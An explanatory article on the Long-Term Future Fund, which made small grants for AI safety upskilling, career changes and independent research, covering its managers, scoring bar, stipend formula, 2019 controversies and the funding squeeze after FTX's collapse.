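# The Long-Term Future Fund's grants for AI safety training and independent research

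## What was the Long-Term Future Fund, and what did it pay people to do?

The Long-Term Future Fund was a charitable fund that made mostly small grants to people and projects trying to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, mainly from advanced artificial intelligence. It ran from 2017 until August 2026, when its managers closed it. Donors gave through EA Funds, a donation platform that came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. A small group of fund managers chose the grants, most of them working a few hours a week alongside another job.

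Many of the grants went to individuals who wanted to work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some wanted to work on AI alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make these systems pursue the aims people intend. The fund covered their living costs or course fees while they studied, gave them an income while they changed careers, or paid them to do research without an employer. Few other funders made grants in AI safety in 2017, according to *Closing the LTFF*, the managers' farewell post.

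### From institutions to individuals

The fund's first manager, Nick Beckstead, worked at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in this field (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). According to a critical post, *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, the fund had made only one grant by April 2018, of about $14,000, while it had more than $1 million available.

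That summer Beckstead gave away all the money left in the fund. In *July 2018*, Beckstead (2018) recommended $488,994 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, and $428,008 for three other established effective altruism organisations. He thought a lack of money held these groups back much less than it once had, so he suggested that they use the grants to save their employees' time, for example by paying for better electronics or childcare. MIRI (2018) described Beckstead as the fund's departing administrator when it announced its grant to supporters.

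Alex Zhu, Helen Toner, Matt Fallshaw, Matt Wage and Oliver Habryka took over the fund. Zhu, Toner and colleagues' *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions* (2018) reported their first decisions. They granted $95,500, a little under half of it to new ventures: a summer school on AI safety, an online forecasting community and an informal meeting beside a large machine-learning conference. More than 50 smaller projects applied despite the very short application window, and according to EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), the managers would have liked to fund about $250,000 worth of them.

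The money to do so came early the next year, from an unexpected donation of about $715,000 partway through a round. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants worth $875,150. Three organisations received a total of $250,000. The other 18 grants went to individuals and small projects, each for $70,000 or less.

After Wage became chair, the fund came to specialise in small grants. EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020) gives two reasons: a private donor cannot easily pay a lone researcher, and large grantmakers such as Open Philanthropy made fewer grants of that size. But in a survey that year, some donors asked for grants to established, reputable institutions, and others had not realised how many of the grants concerned AI.

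Asya Bergal, an AI researcher who had joined in 2020, succeeded Wage as chair in February 2021. Caleb Parikh, the director of EA Funds, followed her. The fund's sources of money also changed in these years. In 2021 it received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. By the end of that year, Bergal expected small donations to fall short of what the fund wanted to spend (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*). In 2022 Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the budget.

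| Period | Applications | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | about $1.3 million | about $38,000 |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | about $9.1 million | about $34,600 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 141 (paid) | $5.36 million | about $38,000 |
| 2017 to August 2026 | | over 820 | just under $35 million | about $42,000 |

The figures for 2023–24 come from the fund's public report on its grants, the payout report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. The average grant was modest and hardly changed across the first three rows, so the fund grew by making far more grants. Its busiest period was the year from March 2022.

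### Applications at any time

In 2019 and 2020 the fund ran three application rounds a year, of roughly 50 applications each. Applicants who missed a deadline waited months for the next decision. In 2021 the managers dropped the rounds and assessed applications as they came in, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) recorded in *July 2021*. The public announcement, *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime (LTFF and EAIF only)*, invited requests from $1,000 to $500,000 and offered anonymity to people who did not want a public write-up.

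Bergal pushed for the switch and later guessed that it had given the fund's impact a pretty big boost. She argued that other funders either opened only at certain times or restricted what they would pay for, so a person who had an unusual idea or needed an answer while other funders were closed might have had nobody else to ask. A grant to such a person makes more difference than a grant to someone another funder would have paid anyway.

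Applications did rise, from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. This is consistent with her view but doesn't prove it, since some of the extra applicants may have had other options. Rolling applications also made planning harder for the fund's part-time managers, who had to track a separate deadline for every applicant instead of preparing for one busy period. The fund tried rounds again for the first quarter of 2025. *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* set a deadline of 15 February and promised replies by the end of March, partly so that applicants would know when to expect one.

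### What the grants paid for

The simplest grants to individuals were upskilling grants, which covered living costs or fees while a person learned what AI safety work requires. An early one gave Orpheus Lummis $10,000 in 2019 to prepare for a doctorate in machine learning. Lummis planned to work through standard textbooks, program well-known learning algorithms from scratch, read the alignment literature and join a safety reading group at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Habryka, who recommended the grant, argued in EA Funds' report that time for self-study matters most to people on a conventional academic path, who might otherwise go straight into making AI more capable without considering safety.

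Later grants of this kind varied widely in size. In March 2023, a PhD-level mathematician got $5,300 to study machine learning for three months, aiming to reproduce a published paper on interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. The same month, Rusheb Shah got $50,000 for six months of self-study and collaboration with researchers, more than four times as much per month. The smallest grants covered fees, such as $1,400 towards an online course in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The largest was $110,000 for one anonymous person to spend a year learning technical alignment.

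A career-transition grant let someone leave other work or study and try to enter the field. Adam Shimi finished a doctorate on the theory of distributed computing in 2020, and in 2021 the fund gave him $60,000 for a year of alignment research while he looked for a post, which the pandemic had made harder to find. Brian Porter received the same sum in 2022 to move from academic philosophy, and Gerold Csendes received $8,200 in 2023 to move from building AI capabilities to safety research. These grants were defined by the intended career change rather than by the daily work, which might be reading textbooks or writing papers.

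The fund gave independent research grants to people it wanted to start research right away, without an employer or university post. In 2019 Zhu recommended $30,000 each for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo to clarify basic concepts in AI safety, and arranged for researchers at MIRI to judge the results. By 2023 some grants were much larger. That April the fund approved $220,000 for Alexander Turner to spend a year researching interpretability and shard theory, a hypothesis about how training forms the values of a learning system. Turner had first received $30,000 in 2019, as a doctoral student who wanted to spend more time on alignment and less on teaching, and received several other grants between those two.

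These kinds of grant overlap. Shimi's, for instance, was both a research stipend and a bridge to a job. The public list in Bergal, Zhang and colleagues' *April 2023* (2023) still gives a rough idea of how common study and career moves were. It covers January 2022 to April 2023 and has 261 rows, each with a one-line purpose. In 53 of them, about a fifth, the purpose includes study, a course, building skills or a change of career. This count includes mixed entries, such as a stipend for "research and upskilling", but excludes those that mention only testing whether a person suits the work, as well as 20 grants towards master's degrees and doctorates.

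Those 53 grants total about $1.1 million, and the median is $14,000. The fund paid out $12.16 million over the same 16 months, so its many grants for learning and changing career made up less than a tenth of the money.

The true share was probably somewhat higher, because the fund had a reason to describe study as research. It was part of a charity, so it had to show that its grants served the public. When Peter Hartree, a former employee of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked for $60,000 for independent study and some side projects in 2021, the managers passed the request to a private donor. Habryka explained in the *December 2021* report that independent study "is sometimes hard to prove public benefit for". A note in the 2023 report, added at the lawyers' request, describes upskilling grants as money for people to become more knowledgeable by researching subjects such as alignment.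 Some of the short "research stipends" in the list may well have paid mainly for learning.

The rest of the money went to a wide mix of things, including doctoral students, Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, a forecasting website, work on preventing pandemics, and new organisations.

### What a grantee did not get

Grantees received money for a project but had no employer. Parikh noted in the *April 2023* report that the fund provided no health insurance, office space or operational support, and that its stipends often gave less financial security than a full-time job. Grantees therefore had to spend part of each stipend on things an employer would normally cover. The fund still expected most of them to work full time, but they had more freedom over how they worked than many organisations allow.

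Grants did not come with a supervisor either, so grantees who wanted one had to find their own. Shimi found Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, who gave him about an hour of informal mentoring a week. Adam Gleave, the manager who assessed Shimi's application, wrote in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) that he counted this mentoring in its favour because he thought it was hard to be a productive researcher in isolation. Two years later, Thomas Larsen, another manager, recommended $50,000 for Joseph Bloom's interpretability research but also encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs at safety organisations, because he thought people generally got more done there than alone.

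The fund's largest single grant to address the shortage of mentors went to MATS, then called SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced ones. In June 2022 the fund gave it $316,000 for an eight-week course in Berkeley, where the scholars and their mentors shared an office. The programme had seven mentors when the fund first supported it and 15 by 2023. Before MATS, according to Parikh, junior researchers who wanted to try alignment work often had to arrange it informally, by writing to strangers or meeting people at conferences.

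The fund also paid people before and after the programme. Viktoria Malyasova got $4,400 to study before it began. Afterwards, Nicky Pochinkov received $50,000 to continue his research for six months, David Udell received $100,000 for a year, and a team of four shared $167,480 to extend their project on detecting dishonesty in AI systems. Parikh saw it as a weakness that MATS scholars had fewer routes into managed jobs than interns at research organisations, who can be hired where they interned, and that many scholars came back to the fund for money to work independently.

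## How did the grantmakers choose people and set their pay?

Each application went to one fund manager, its principal investigator, who weighed the likely benefits, risks and cost and then scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. If the average exceeded the funding bar, the fund made the grant. In August 2023, *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, by Parikh and another manager, Linch Zhang, put the bar at 2.9, up from 2.5 a month earlier and 2.0 before November 2022.

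If the investigator gave an application 3.5 and a colleague gave it 2.0, its average of 2.75 would have been high enough to pass in July 2023 but too low in August.

Managers used scores mostly to judge how likely an application was to clear the bar, not to measure how much good the grant would do. They therefore scored borderline applications carefully and clearly strong or weak ones more roughly. One manager guessed in 2023 that they explicitly estimated costs and benefits for only 5 to 20% of grants. Another usually asked whether the same money would be better spent on several imaginary grants that were each only just worth making.

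Bergal and colleagues reported that the managers accepted 37.4% of all applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and 50% of those that got past a first reading. These figures imply that the managers desk-rejected about a quarter of applications, meaning they refused them without a full assessment.

### Backing one manager's enthusiasm

Averaging scores can favour an application that divides the managers over one that they both quite like. With the bar at 2.9, an application scored 5 and 1 passes with an average of 3.0, while one scored 2.8 by both managers fails. The managers wanted roughly this result. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues described a general policy of leaning towards a grant when one manager was very excited about it and the others were more or less neutral. They based it on hits-based giving, which means accepting that most grants will achieve little because a few may achieve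 a great deal. On this view, one manager's strong excitement is a better sign of a possible hit than mild approval from everyone.

The managers had worried about consensus since at least 2019. Habryka described that year's voting in the comments under the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) announcement of the April grants. Each manager first scored the applications separately, abstaining if they had a conflict of interest. They then held video calls about every application with at least one supporter, followed up with applicants and referees, and revised their scores. Some of them disliked the outcome because the top of the list filled up with projects that everyone thought vaguely good but nobody was keen on, so the managers tried another method halfway through. Each manager proposed how to spend 15% of the budget, mostly at their own discretion, though a colleague could veto a grant. Each also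 made a second, larger set of proposals, which the managers would add together until the money ran out. The new method made little difference in that round, adding one grant and removing another.

The fund later applied this policy when Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains about 15 websites and other projects for people interested in AI safety, asked for $99,330. The principal investigator strongly supported the grant, but two other managers looked at it closely and doubted that it met the bar. Some worried that the group was taking on too many projects, and that weak websites might put newcomers off the field. Habryka was not very enthusiastic about any single project, but he had heard of many people who had benefited from the group's support. The managers voted, and the grant passed.

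This policy makes sense only if managers can recognise a hit in advance. If a manager's excitement mostly reflects personal taste or friendship with the applicant, the policy gives more weight to those. Habryka raised a version of this problem in 2019, when deciding how much to give MIRI. He expected a few projects to matter far more than the rest, but noted that this helps a funder only if it can identify them, and he was very unsure that he could.

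### What counted in an applicant's favour

The fund set out its criteria in the appendices to the April 2023 report, at its lawyers' request. Applicants had to show that they had the skills for the work or study they planned, through experience, credentials or "a particularly remarkable application". The grant also generally had to either fund a project that could improve humanity's long-term prospects, whether or not the applicant shared that goal, or help someone build a useful career. Applicants seeking career support had to show a strong interest in a priority area such as AI risk or biosecurity, for example through an application that showed they knew the field.

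The separate note on upskilling grants described the recipients as "qualified and thoughtful individuals". The criteria also included people starting out, people considering a career change and people with several years' experience, so they excluded very few people by career stage. A fund manager later explained that parts of the text were a compromise with the charity that housed EA Funds, and that anyone with a relevant project could apply. The criteria set a minimum but give little information about how managers chose among the many applicants who met it.

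In the Long-Term Future Fund's post on marginal grants, Linch Zhang described the sort of applicant the managers would neither obviously accept nor obviously reject. This person is finishing, or has just finished, a degree at an Ivy League or comparable university, and wants money for independent research that the managers don't find especially compelling. A fairly prominent researcher may be mentoring the applicant and be excited about the project, while the managers and some of their advisers are not. Or the applicant may want to take an introductory course on AI safety, or to spend time reading and thinking about which global risks are most pressing, with a view to changing career. The applicant has been to effective altruism events or joined a reading group, and seems more able than average but not exceptional.

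Zhang would have thought more highly of such a person if he had seen more signs of dedication, a longer record of relevant work or evidence of unusual talent. He would have thought less of them for dishonesty, a habit of taking risky action without consulting others, or rumours of bad conduct too slight for a formal investigation. Without any of these factors, he thought the typical application of this kind would have fallen slightly below the 2.5 bar and just cleared the earlier bar of 2.0.

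The post also lists fictional grants. To create them, Parikh ranked six months of real applications by score and grouped them by how much money the fund would need before it paid for them, and Zhang then blended examples from each group. One grant near the top is a one-year stipend of $55,000 for a highly recommended theoretical computer science PhD who lives somewhere cheap and wants to look for new ways advanced AI models fail. Another, much further down, is $85,000 for a computer science PhD who already received money from the fund to learn machine learning, "without substantial results," and now wants to move into a different kind of theory.

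### Rejections for private reasons

The fund turned down some projects that had looked good at first. Linch (2023) warned in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* that when a fairly well-known project has no funding, other grantmakers may have a reason for not funding it. Zhang and colleagues later wrote that the fund's reason for these rejections was often surprising private information.

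Other donors risk adverse selection. Suppose ten promising projects apply to a fund, which learns something damaging about two of them and pays for the other eight. A donor who then looks for promising projects without money will find mostly those two. The Long-Term Future Fund could not easily warn other donors, since some of what it knew was confidential. Publishing criticism of rejected applicants would also have taken time and might have discouraged good people from applying.

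One reader replied that early grants resemble early investments in start-ups, where missing the one great success is worse than funding many failures. This reasoning, which underlies hits-based giving, applies well to projects that might simply fail. It is a weaker answer to the worry about dishonest or reckless people, because they can do harm.

A rejection was also hard for outsiders to interpret. In 2019 Habryka listed common reasons for turning people down, and the first was that the plan seemed good but he did not have time to assess the applicant. Outsiders could not tell such an applicant from someone rejected because of a damaging secret. Some other funders reportedly treated a lack of money from the fund as a warning, so an applicant the fund had no time to assess could lose support elsewhere.

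### Three decisions

The managers often backed people whose plans they doubted. Habryka did so for years with Alexander Turner, who was working on impact measures when he first applied in 2019. These are meant to stop an AI system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Habryka thought this work was very unlikely to solve the central problems of alignment, but he recommended $30,000 because he admired how Turner worked. Turner had publicly reviewed a long series of mathematics textbooks, begun to think about open problems before he finished studying, and asked for criticism early. Habryka also consulted alignment researchers whose judgement he trusted, and wrote that without their support he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one that large.

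By 2023, Habryka could judge Turner by his own results. He was still not very excited about Turner's latest direction, shard theory, or about Turner's earlier attempt to prove when AI systems would seek power. Yet in the report by Bergal and colleagues, he ranked the grants to Turner among the fund's best in recent years. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from approaches Habryka thought would lead nowhere. Habryka argued that funders should especially reward work that shows they were partly wrong, since they learn less from work whose value they were already sure of. He also regretted the formal, academic style of the power-seeking papers, which he thought had led readers to overestimate how much the papers proved.

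Thomas Larsen's case for giving Joseph Bloom $50,000 depended more on what would have happened without the grant. Bloom had found circuits, small working parts of a neural network, in a model that learns to choose actions in a simple simulated environment. A referee placed him among the top three participants in ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers. Larsen expected that without the grant, Bloom would look for other funding and then apply for engineering jobs at safety organisations. Larsen preferred those jobs to independent research, but competition for them was stiff and Bloom would probably not get one. In that case, Larsen thought it would be great to pay him to do independent research.

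The third applicant, Gabriel Mukobi, asked for help with nine months of tuition for a master's degree in computer science at Stanford, and the fund gave him $40,680. He had top marks as an undergraduate there, had worked on alignment as an intern, and had founded and led the university's AI alignment group. Some managers doubted his proposed research, but they did not consider this decisive because the grant was meant to build skills. They were less sure that master's degrees were worth funding at all.

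The fund's managers compared Mukobi with the MATS graduates who were only just strong enough to fund, since the money might otherwise have gone to them. They judged him better than the typical MATS graduate at setting his own direction and motivating himself. A university would also give him more social support than solitary research, and a degree would help him if he went on to a doctorate or into policy. However, he would probably get less mentoring on alignment than graduates who stayed on with MATS. Overall, the managers thought the comparison favoured him.

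### Setting the stipend

To set a stipend, a manager first estimated what the applicant would earn for similar industry work in the place they planned to live, then compared about 70% of that figure with the request. If the two were close, the applicant got the amount requested. If not, the manager could adjust the amount for factors such as past achievements, and was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then checked the amount. Parikh described this as a common procedure, especially for new and unproven grantees, rather than a fixed rule.

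For someone who could earn $100,000 a year in industry, 70% is $70,000 a year, or $35,000 for six months. The fund would probably have reduced a request for $50,000 but approved one for $33,000 in full. In 2023–24, for example, it gave the video maker Robert Miles the $71,000 stipend he asked for, although Zhang and colleagues considered it well below what he could have earned elsewhere.

Habryka said the rule had two aims. Stipends had to be high enough to keep able people from going into industry, where Parikh thought some could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies. They also had to be low enough to deter people who wanted easy money and little supervision. The simple formula also let applicants work out a reasonable request themselves, without a long negotiation.

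The discount was steeper than it looks, because self-employed people have to cover their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Habryka thought they should earn 20 to 40% more than employees for this reason. By that measure, a $70,000 stipend was worth about as much as a salary of $50,000 to $58,000, unless the manager added an allowance for those costs. Basing stipends on local pay may also help explain why they varied so much for similar work.

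Some readers objected that much of the work was academic research, so academic pay would be a fairer comparison. One reply was that professors are partly rewarded with prestige, job security and power over their students, while the fund could offer only money. That argument works well for tenured professors, but a fund manager noted in the same discussion that most grantees were at the level of graduate students, postdoctoral researchers or new professors. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers have little prestige or security to make up for low pay. For grantees at those levels, an academic benchmark would usually have meant a smaller stipend. Whether that would have been a mistake depends on what each person would otherwise have done. A machine-learning engineer could take an industry job, while a philosopher hoping to enter the field may have had no such offer. By 2023 Habryka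 himself was unsure of the rule and thought it plausible that the fund should cut stipends sharply and accept losing some talented people.

### The dispute of April 2019

The managers' reasons drew the most public scrutiny in April 2019, when the fund announced 23 recommended grants worth $923,150. Matt Wage explained most of his recommendations in two or three sentences. Habryka wrote up most of the list, often at length, and included his doubts and conflicts of interest. For instance, he mentioned that he lived in the same house as Connor Flexman, for whom he recommended $20,000. He said he wanted to give the real reasons for each grant, even when other reasons would have been easier to defend.

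The announcement drew more than 180 comments. Many were about a $28,000 grant for printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction novel that teaches scientific reasoning. The books were to go to about 650 young people at two mathematics olympiads, at roughly $43 a set. One critic found no evidence that this was among the best uses of the money. The critic argued that books about effective altruism would be cheaper and more relevant, and that olympiad medallists could already reason well.

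Habryka replied that he did not want to recruit anyone, and that it would be wrong to press teenagers to join a movement. He wanted to help some very able people think better, and several leading people in the field had told him the book had helped them do this. The organisers also liked the book and were willing to hand it out, and he doubted they would hand out the alternatives. On the broader criticism, he argued that grantmakers should fund what they believe works best even when they can't fully convey the evidence, provided they explain what they can and look for counterarguments. This standard is reasonable for a fund that takes risks, but it makes donors rely heavily on the managers' judgement.

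Other critics objected to a $20,000 grant to Lauren Lee, a former instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking. She had left with burnout and wanted time to recover and try new projects. One commenter said that someone with two years in the field should have accomplished more, and feared that the fund was handing out comfortable positions to members of the San Francisco Bay Area community. Habryka had already acknowledged in his write-up that he did not know her work well enough to judge it and was relying on people he trusted. He expected to refuse a renewal unless she came back with an exciting new project.

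CFAR was to receive $150,000 with no conditions, although Habryka had written at length about its decline since its founders left. When a commenter asked why there were none, Habryka answered that outsiders often misjudge what an organisation can change, and that conditions encourage it to do the minimum and hide its problems. He preferred to give the money unconditionally and say clearly what would affect the next grant.

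The most serious criticism was about personal networks. Habryka had said that some good plans failed to get funding because he could not assess people he did not know, and commenters thought it unfair that knowing a grantmaker should matter so much. He replied that he had never dealt directly with about six of the fourteen or so grantees he had written up, and that recommendations from trusted people and good public writing counted too. He estimated that checking a stranger properly took another five to ten hours, and without such checks he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. With about 100 applications in a month, the checks would have required roughly two full-time staff. One critic thought that was reasonable for giving away nearly $1 million.

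Habryka's reply explains the preference for insiders, but the preference remains. When he recommended $30,000 for Tegan McCaslin, a researcher who had just left another AI organisation, he openly argued that helping someone who has already earned the community's trust is cheaper than finding someone new. Outsiders therefore had to be more obviously impressive to get the same grant.

The list of grants changed before the fund paid out. EA Funds' final report lists two fewer grants, and its total is $48,000 lower. That difference fits only if the report omits the grant for olympiad books and one of the round's two $20,000 grants, either Lee's or Flexman's.

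Several commenters defended Habryka. One found his write-ups more informative than a typical report from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and warned that if he had to defend each one against hostile readers, future managers would publish less. Habryka said afterwards he was quite happy with how the discussion had gone. Later reports did explain a much smaller share of grants. The one for January 2022 to April 2023 discusses 15 of more than 300 grants at length. Growth in applications could explain this as easily as fear of criticism.

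## How did the fund cope with less money and little oversight after 2022?

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the FTX Future Fund, a large new funder of work on AI risk and other global dangers, shut down, so many people needed money from elsewhere. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund had already doubled since late 2021, and they kept rising in early 2023. Meanwhile donations were falling, partly because technology shares and cryptocurrencies had done badly.

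The fund spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023. On 3 July it had $992,870 left, enough for about one more month at that rate, according to its *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*.

### Leaving Open Philanthropy

The fund was also trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied almost half its money in 2022. Bergal chaired the fund while working at Open Philanthropy, and her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised Parikh. After the FTX Future Fund closed, both funders wanted the field to have another visibly independent funder, so that people could disagree with Open Philanthropy more freely. In an August 2023 update from EA Funds, Parikh also wrote that some fund managers wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than he thought necessary.

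Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a temporary match. For six months it would add $2 to every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million. Parikh expected about $120,000 a month in donations, which the match would raise to $360,000. The managers believed they could spend $1 million a month well, so they would still be about $640,000 a month short.

The match gave donors a better reason to contribute. Under the old arrangement, an extra dollar from the public might have led Open Philanthropy to cut its own grant by a dollar. But a $1 donation added less than $3 to the field, because Open Philanthropy would probably have spent the matching money on other grants with similar aims, as Zabel acknowledged.

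The appeal had raised about $1.1 million by 13 September 2023, or $3.3 million with the match, according to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch Zhang and Parikh, 2023). That was enough for the fund to spend about $550,000 a month. Donors had used up the whole match by 21 December (EA Funds, 2023).

### What the higher bar cut

The fund did not usually save money from one year to the next, so the managers responded to lower donations by raising the funding bar. They raised it to 2.5 in November 2022, after Bergal estimated how much money remained across the field. At that bar, they would have turned down 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022. They raised it again to 2.9 in August 2023 because the fund's own cash was running out. That summer they also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the applications that had cleared the bar. The bar peaked around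 September 2023 and had returned to about its early 2023 level by mid-2024, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues.

The fund accepted 19.3% of all applications, including those it desk-rejected, from May 2023 to March 2024, down from the 37.4% that Bergal and colleagues reported for January 2022 to April 2023. It handled about 75 applications a month in both periods, so a rise in applications can't explain the fall. Desk rejections, which managers make at first reading, fell slightly to just under a fifth of applications, while the acceptance rate among the rest dropped by more than half, to 23.7%. The share of all applicants who were rejected after a full assessment therefore rose from about 37% to 62%.

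In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund published a set of fictional grants that give an idea of who missed out on funding. Each level in the table adds grants that the fund could not have afforded at the level above.

| Money for six months | Funding bar | Training or career change | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety over four months | $120,000 for a machine-learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability over a year |
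| $5 million | 2.5 | $50 an hour for a cybersecurity PhD to learn about AI safety and do research | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher for nine months |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD, already funded once without much result, to change research area | $11,000 for extra human ratings in a study of ways to fine-tune language models |

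With the bar at 2.9, the fund could pay for everything at the $1 million level but only part of the $5 million level. The money raised by mid-September covered about half of that level. Even in a severe shortage, the fund could still pay for some training, especially if it cost as little as the physics student's four months. But a junior software engineer who wanted $40,000 to continue alignment research, with some money for upskilling, would have been funded only if the bar were lower than the fund had ever set it. These examples are only a rough guide, since Zhang left out most of what the managers would have known about each applicant.

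The managers had few ways to stretch the money. They fairly often offered applicants less than requested, but a 20% cut could make a grant unattractive to someone with a well-paid alternative. One donor suggested paying people for three months at a time, so that the fund could support more people until larger donors arrived. A manager replied that living on a 12-month grant was already hard, and that people with only three months of funding would spend much of that time looking for jobs.

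### From beginners to people with training

In November 2023 the managers published ten fictionalised applications that they had narrowly turned down. One came from a software engineer with seven years' experience at prominent technology companies. He wanted $50,000, half his previous salary, to spend six months taking courses, running interpretability experiments and preparing for interviews at safety organisations. Another applicant had done fairly well with a smaller grant from the fund and wanted $50,000 to build lie detectors for language models. Zhang and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that the fund could narrowly accept applications like these when the bar eased.

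A year later the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more borderline cases, without saying which ones it had accepted. They included $60,000 for six months of research on deception in language models, by someone who had published at major machine-learning conferences, and $175,000 for three years of doctoral work on predicting how AI systems behave. The smallest was $6,000 for a published researcher with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. None of the nine was mainly for a beginner's studies or a career change, while at least three of the ten cases on the 2023 list were career moves.

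Two short lists of fictionalised cases are weak evidence of a trend, but Zhang described the same change directly in the fund's *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* in December 2024. He wrote that the fund was making fewer career-transition grants to people starting out. It was funding more people who were already successful in mid-career, and more who had some training and could do useful work immediately. MATS graduates were the main example of the second group. Usually more than two-thirds of each MATS cohort applied to the fund, many with competitive applications. Habryka had blamed part of the 2023 shortage on MATS graduates, whose applications were urgent and unusually good.

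Lack of money was only one reason for the change. Beginners also had more options by then, because BlueDot Impact ran introductory courses, MATS provided mentors, and employers were hiring junior researchers earlier. Zhang welcomed this, partly because he thought "the experience of being a grantee can often be quite poor".

### Slow answers

Slow decisions were part of that poor experience. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) accepted a fair share of the blame as she prepared to step down as chair. The median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap suggests that a minority of applicants waited a very long time.

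Bergal thought that the fund's structure could not handle so many applications. Its managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week and had no formal boss at the fund, so she could not count on them to work regular hours. For most applications, one manager made the assessment alone, and Bergal then checked the decision. Managers left often, and their replacements needed more of her time, so applications piled up waiting for her. The managers also stopped discussing most grants with each other.

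In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session that Zhang (2023) organised, one manager said the fund was making about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. The manager guessed that one team at Open Philanthropy made 350 to 450 with seven or eight people, or about a third as many per person, though its grants were much larger.

One person who applied at the end of April 2023 emailed twice over four months without getting a reply, and a manager apologised for missing the messages. Another person had just spoken to an applicant who didn't know the fund was holding some applications back. In the September session, a commenter pointed out that the fund still promised an answer within eight weeks on its website. The commenter argued that if the fund couldn't get the basics right, donors should look elsewhere for an alternative to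 Open Philanthropy.

The managers disagreed about how fair this was. One accepted the criticism and admitted often feeling disorganised in the job. Parikh replied that he had heard similar complaints about other funders in effective altruism. An experienced charity fundraiser guessed that a two-month reply was faster than at 80% of foundations. But foundations mostly fund organisations, which can keep paying their staff while they wait. A person who needs a stipend to live on may have to take another job before hearing back.

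The shortage of money also made the delays worse. The managers held on to applications that fell between the old bar and the new one, hoping for donations, and tried to pass some to other funders. They also deliberated longer over borderline cases and spent more time fundraising. The fund's reputation suffered for some time. A commenter on a later appeal from the EAIF, EA Funds' separate fund for community projects, recalled that the Long-Term Future Fund had put some applicants off altogether.

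### Who supervised the managers?

Rebecca Kagan, a former fund manager, thought speed was only part of the problem. Commenting on Bergal's post, she wrote that managers had a fair amount of power but very little time and little training or support, so they relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions of applicants. People already known in effective altruism got money easily, while the fund was much less likely to notice promising outsiders. Kagan had left because, after FTX collapsed, she was busy on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds. She stayed away because she had grown sceptical of moving money mostly within existing social circles "with relatively little supervision".

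Critics had made a similar complaint in 2019, but Kagan had helped make the decisions. She wanted the fund to hire managers with more time, even if they had less expertise. Bergal was doubtful, because weaker managers had sometimes wanted to reject very good applications or had missed serious risks. She could not tell from their summaries when they had made these mistakes, so she read the full applications herself.

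Joel Becker, another commenter, suggested, as a compromise, that junior managers approve low-risk grants alone and send only the risky ones to a senior colleague. This would have suited many upskilling grants, where the most likely failure is that someone studies for a few months and then does something else. It would have done less for applicants whom a junior manager wrongly rejected.

In June 2025 a critic who had run an AI policy organisation made a broader case against informal decisions. They looked up the staff of five AI safety funders, including this one, and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. Foundations often publish a scoring guide that says how many points each achievement earns. The critic wanted AI safety funders to do the same, but to be able to override the total if they explained why. The Long-Term Future Fund had published broad criteria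 and used numerical scores, but it had no public rule connecting the criteria to the scores. A scoring guide would have helped rejected applicants understand what they lacked, but it would have fitted badly with the fund's habit of backing unusual projects that one manager loved, unless managers often overrode the scores.

In their appeal, Linch Zhang and Parikh warned donors that the fund gave grantees less guidance than the head of a medium-sized organisation would, and might be less able to stop them from spreading dangerous information or damaging the field's reputation. They considered this inherent in making small grants and did not expect to fix it.

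### More grants or more explanation

Bergal had also stopped requiring detailed payout reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. The fund listed its grants in a database instead. She hoped that managers would still write about their grants voluntarily, but later admitted that this was never going to happen without encouragement. She also let grantees stay out of the public record, which she believed brought in better applications. She regretted the lack of reports but still thought that making more good grants mattered more.

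About 11% of the money the fund recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants that it did not report publicly. In the next 11 months, 13 grantees who received $529,819 asked the fund not to report their grants publicly, and another 25, who received $790,251, asked it to leave out their names. These 38 grantees received about a quarter of the money paid out in that period.

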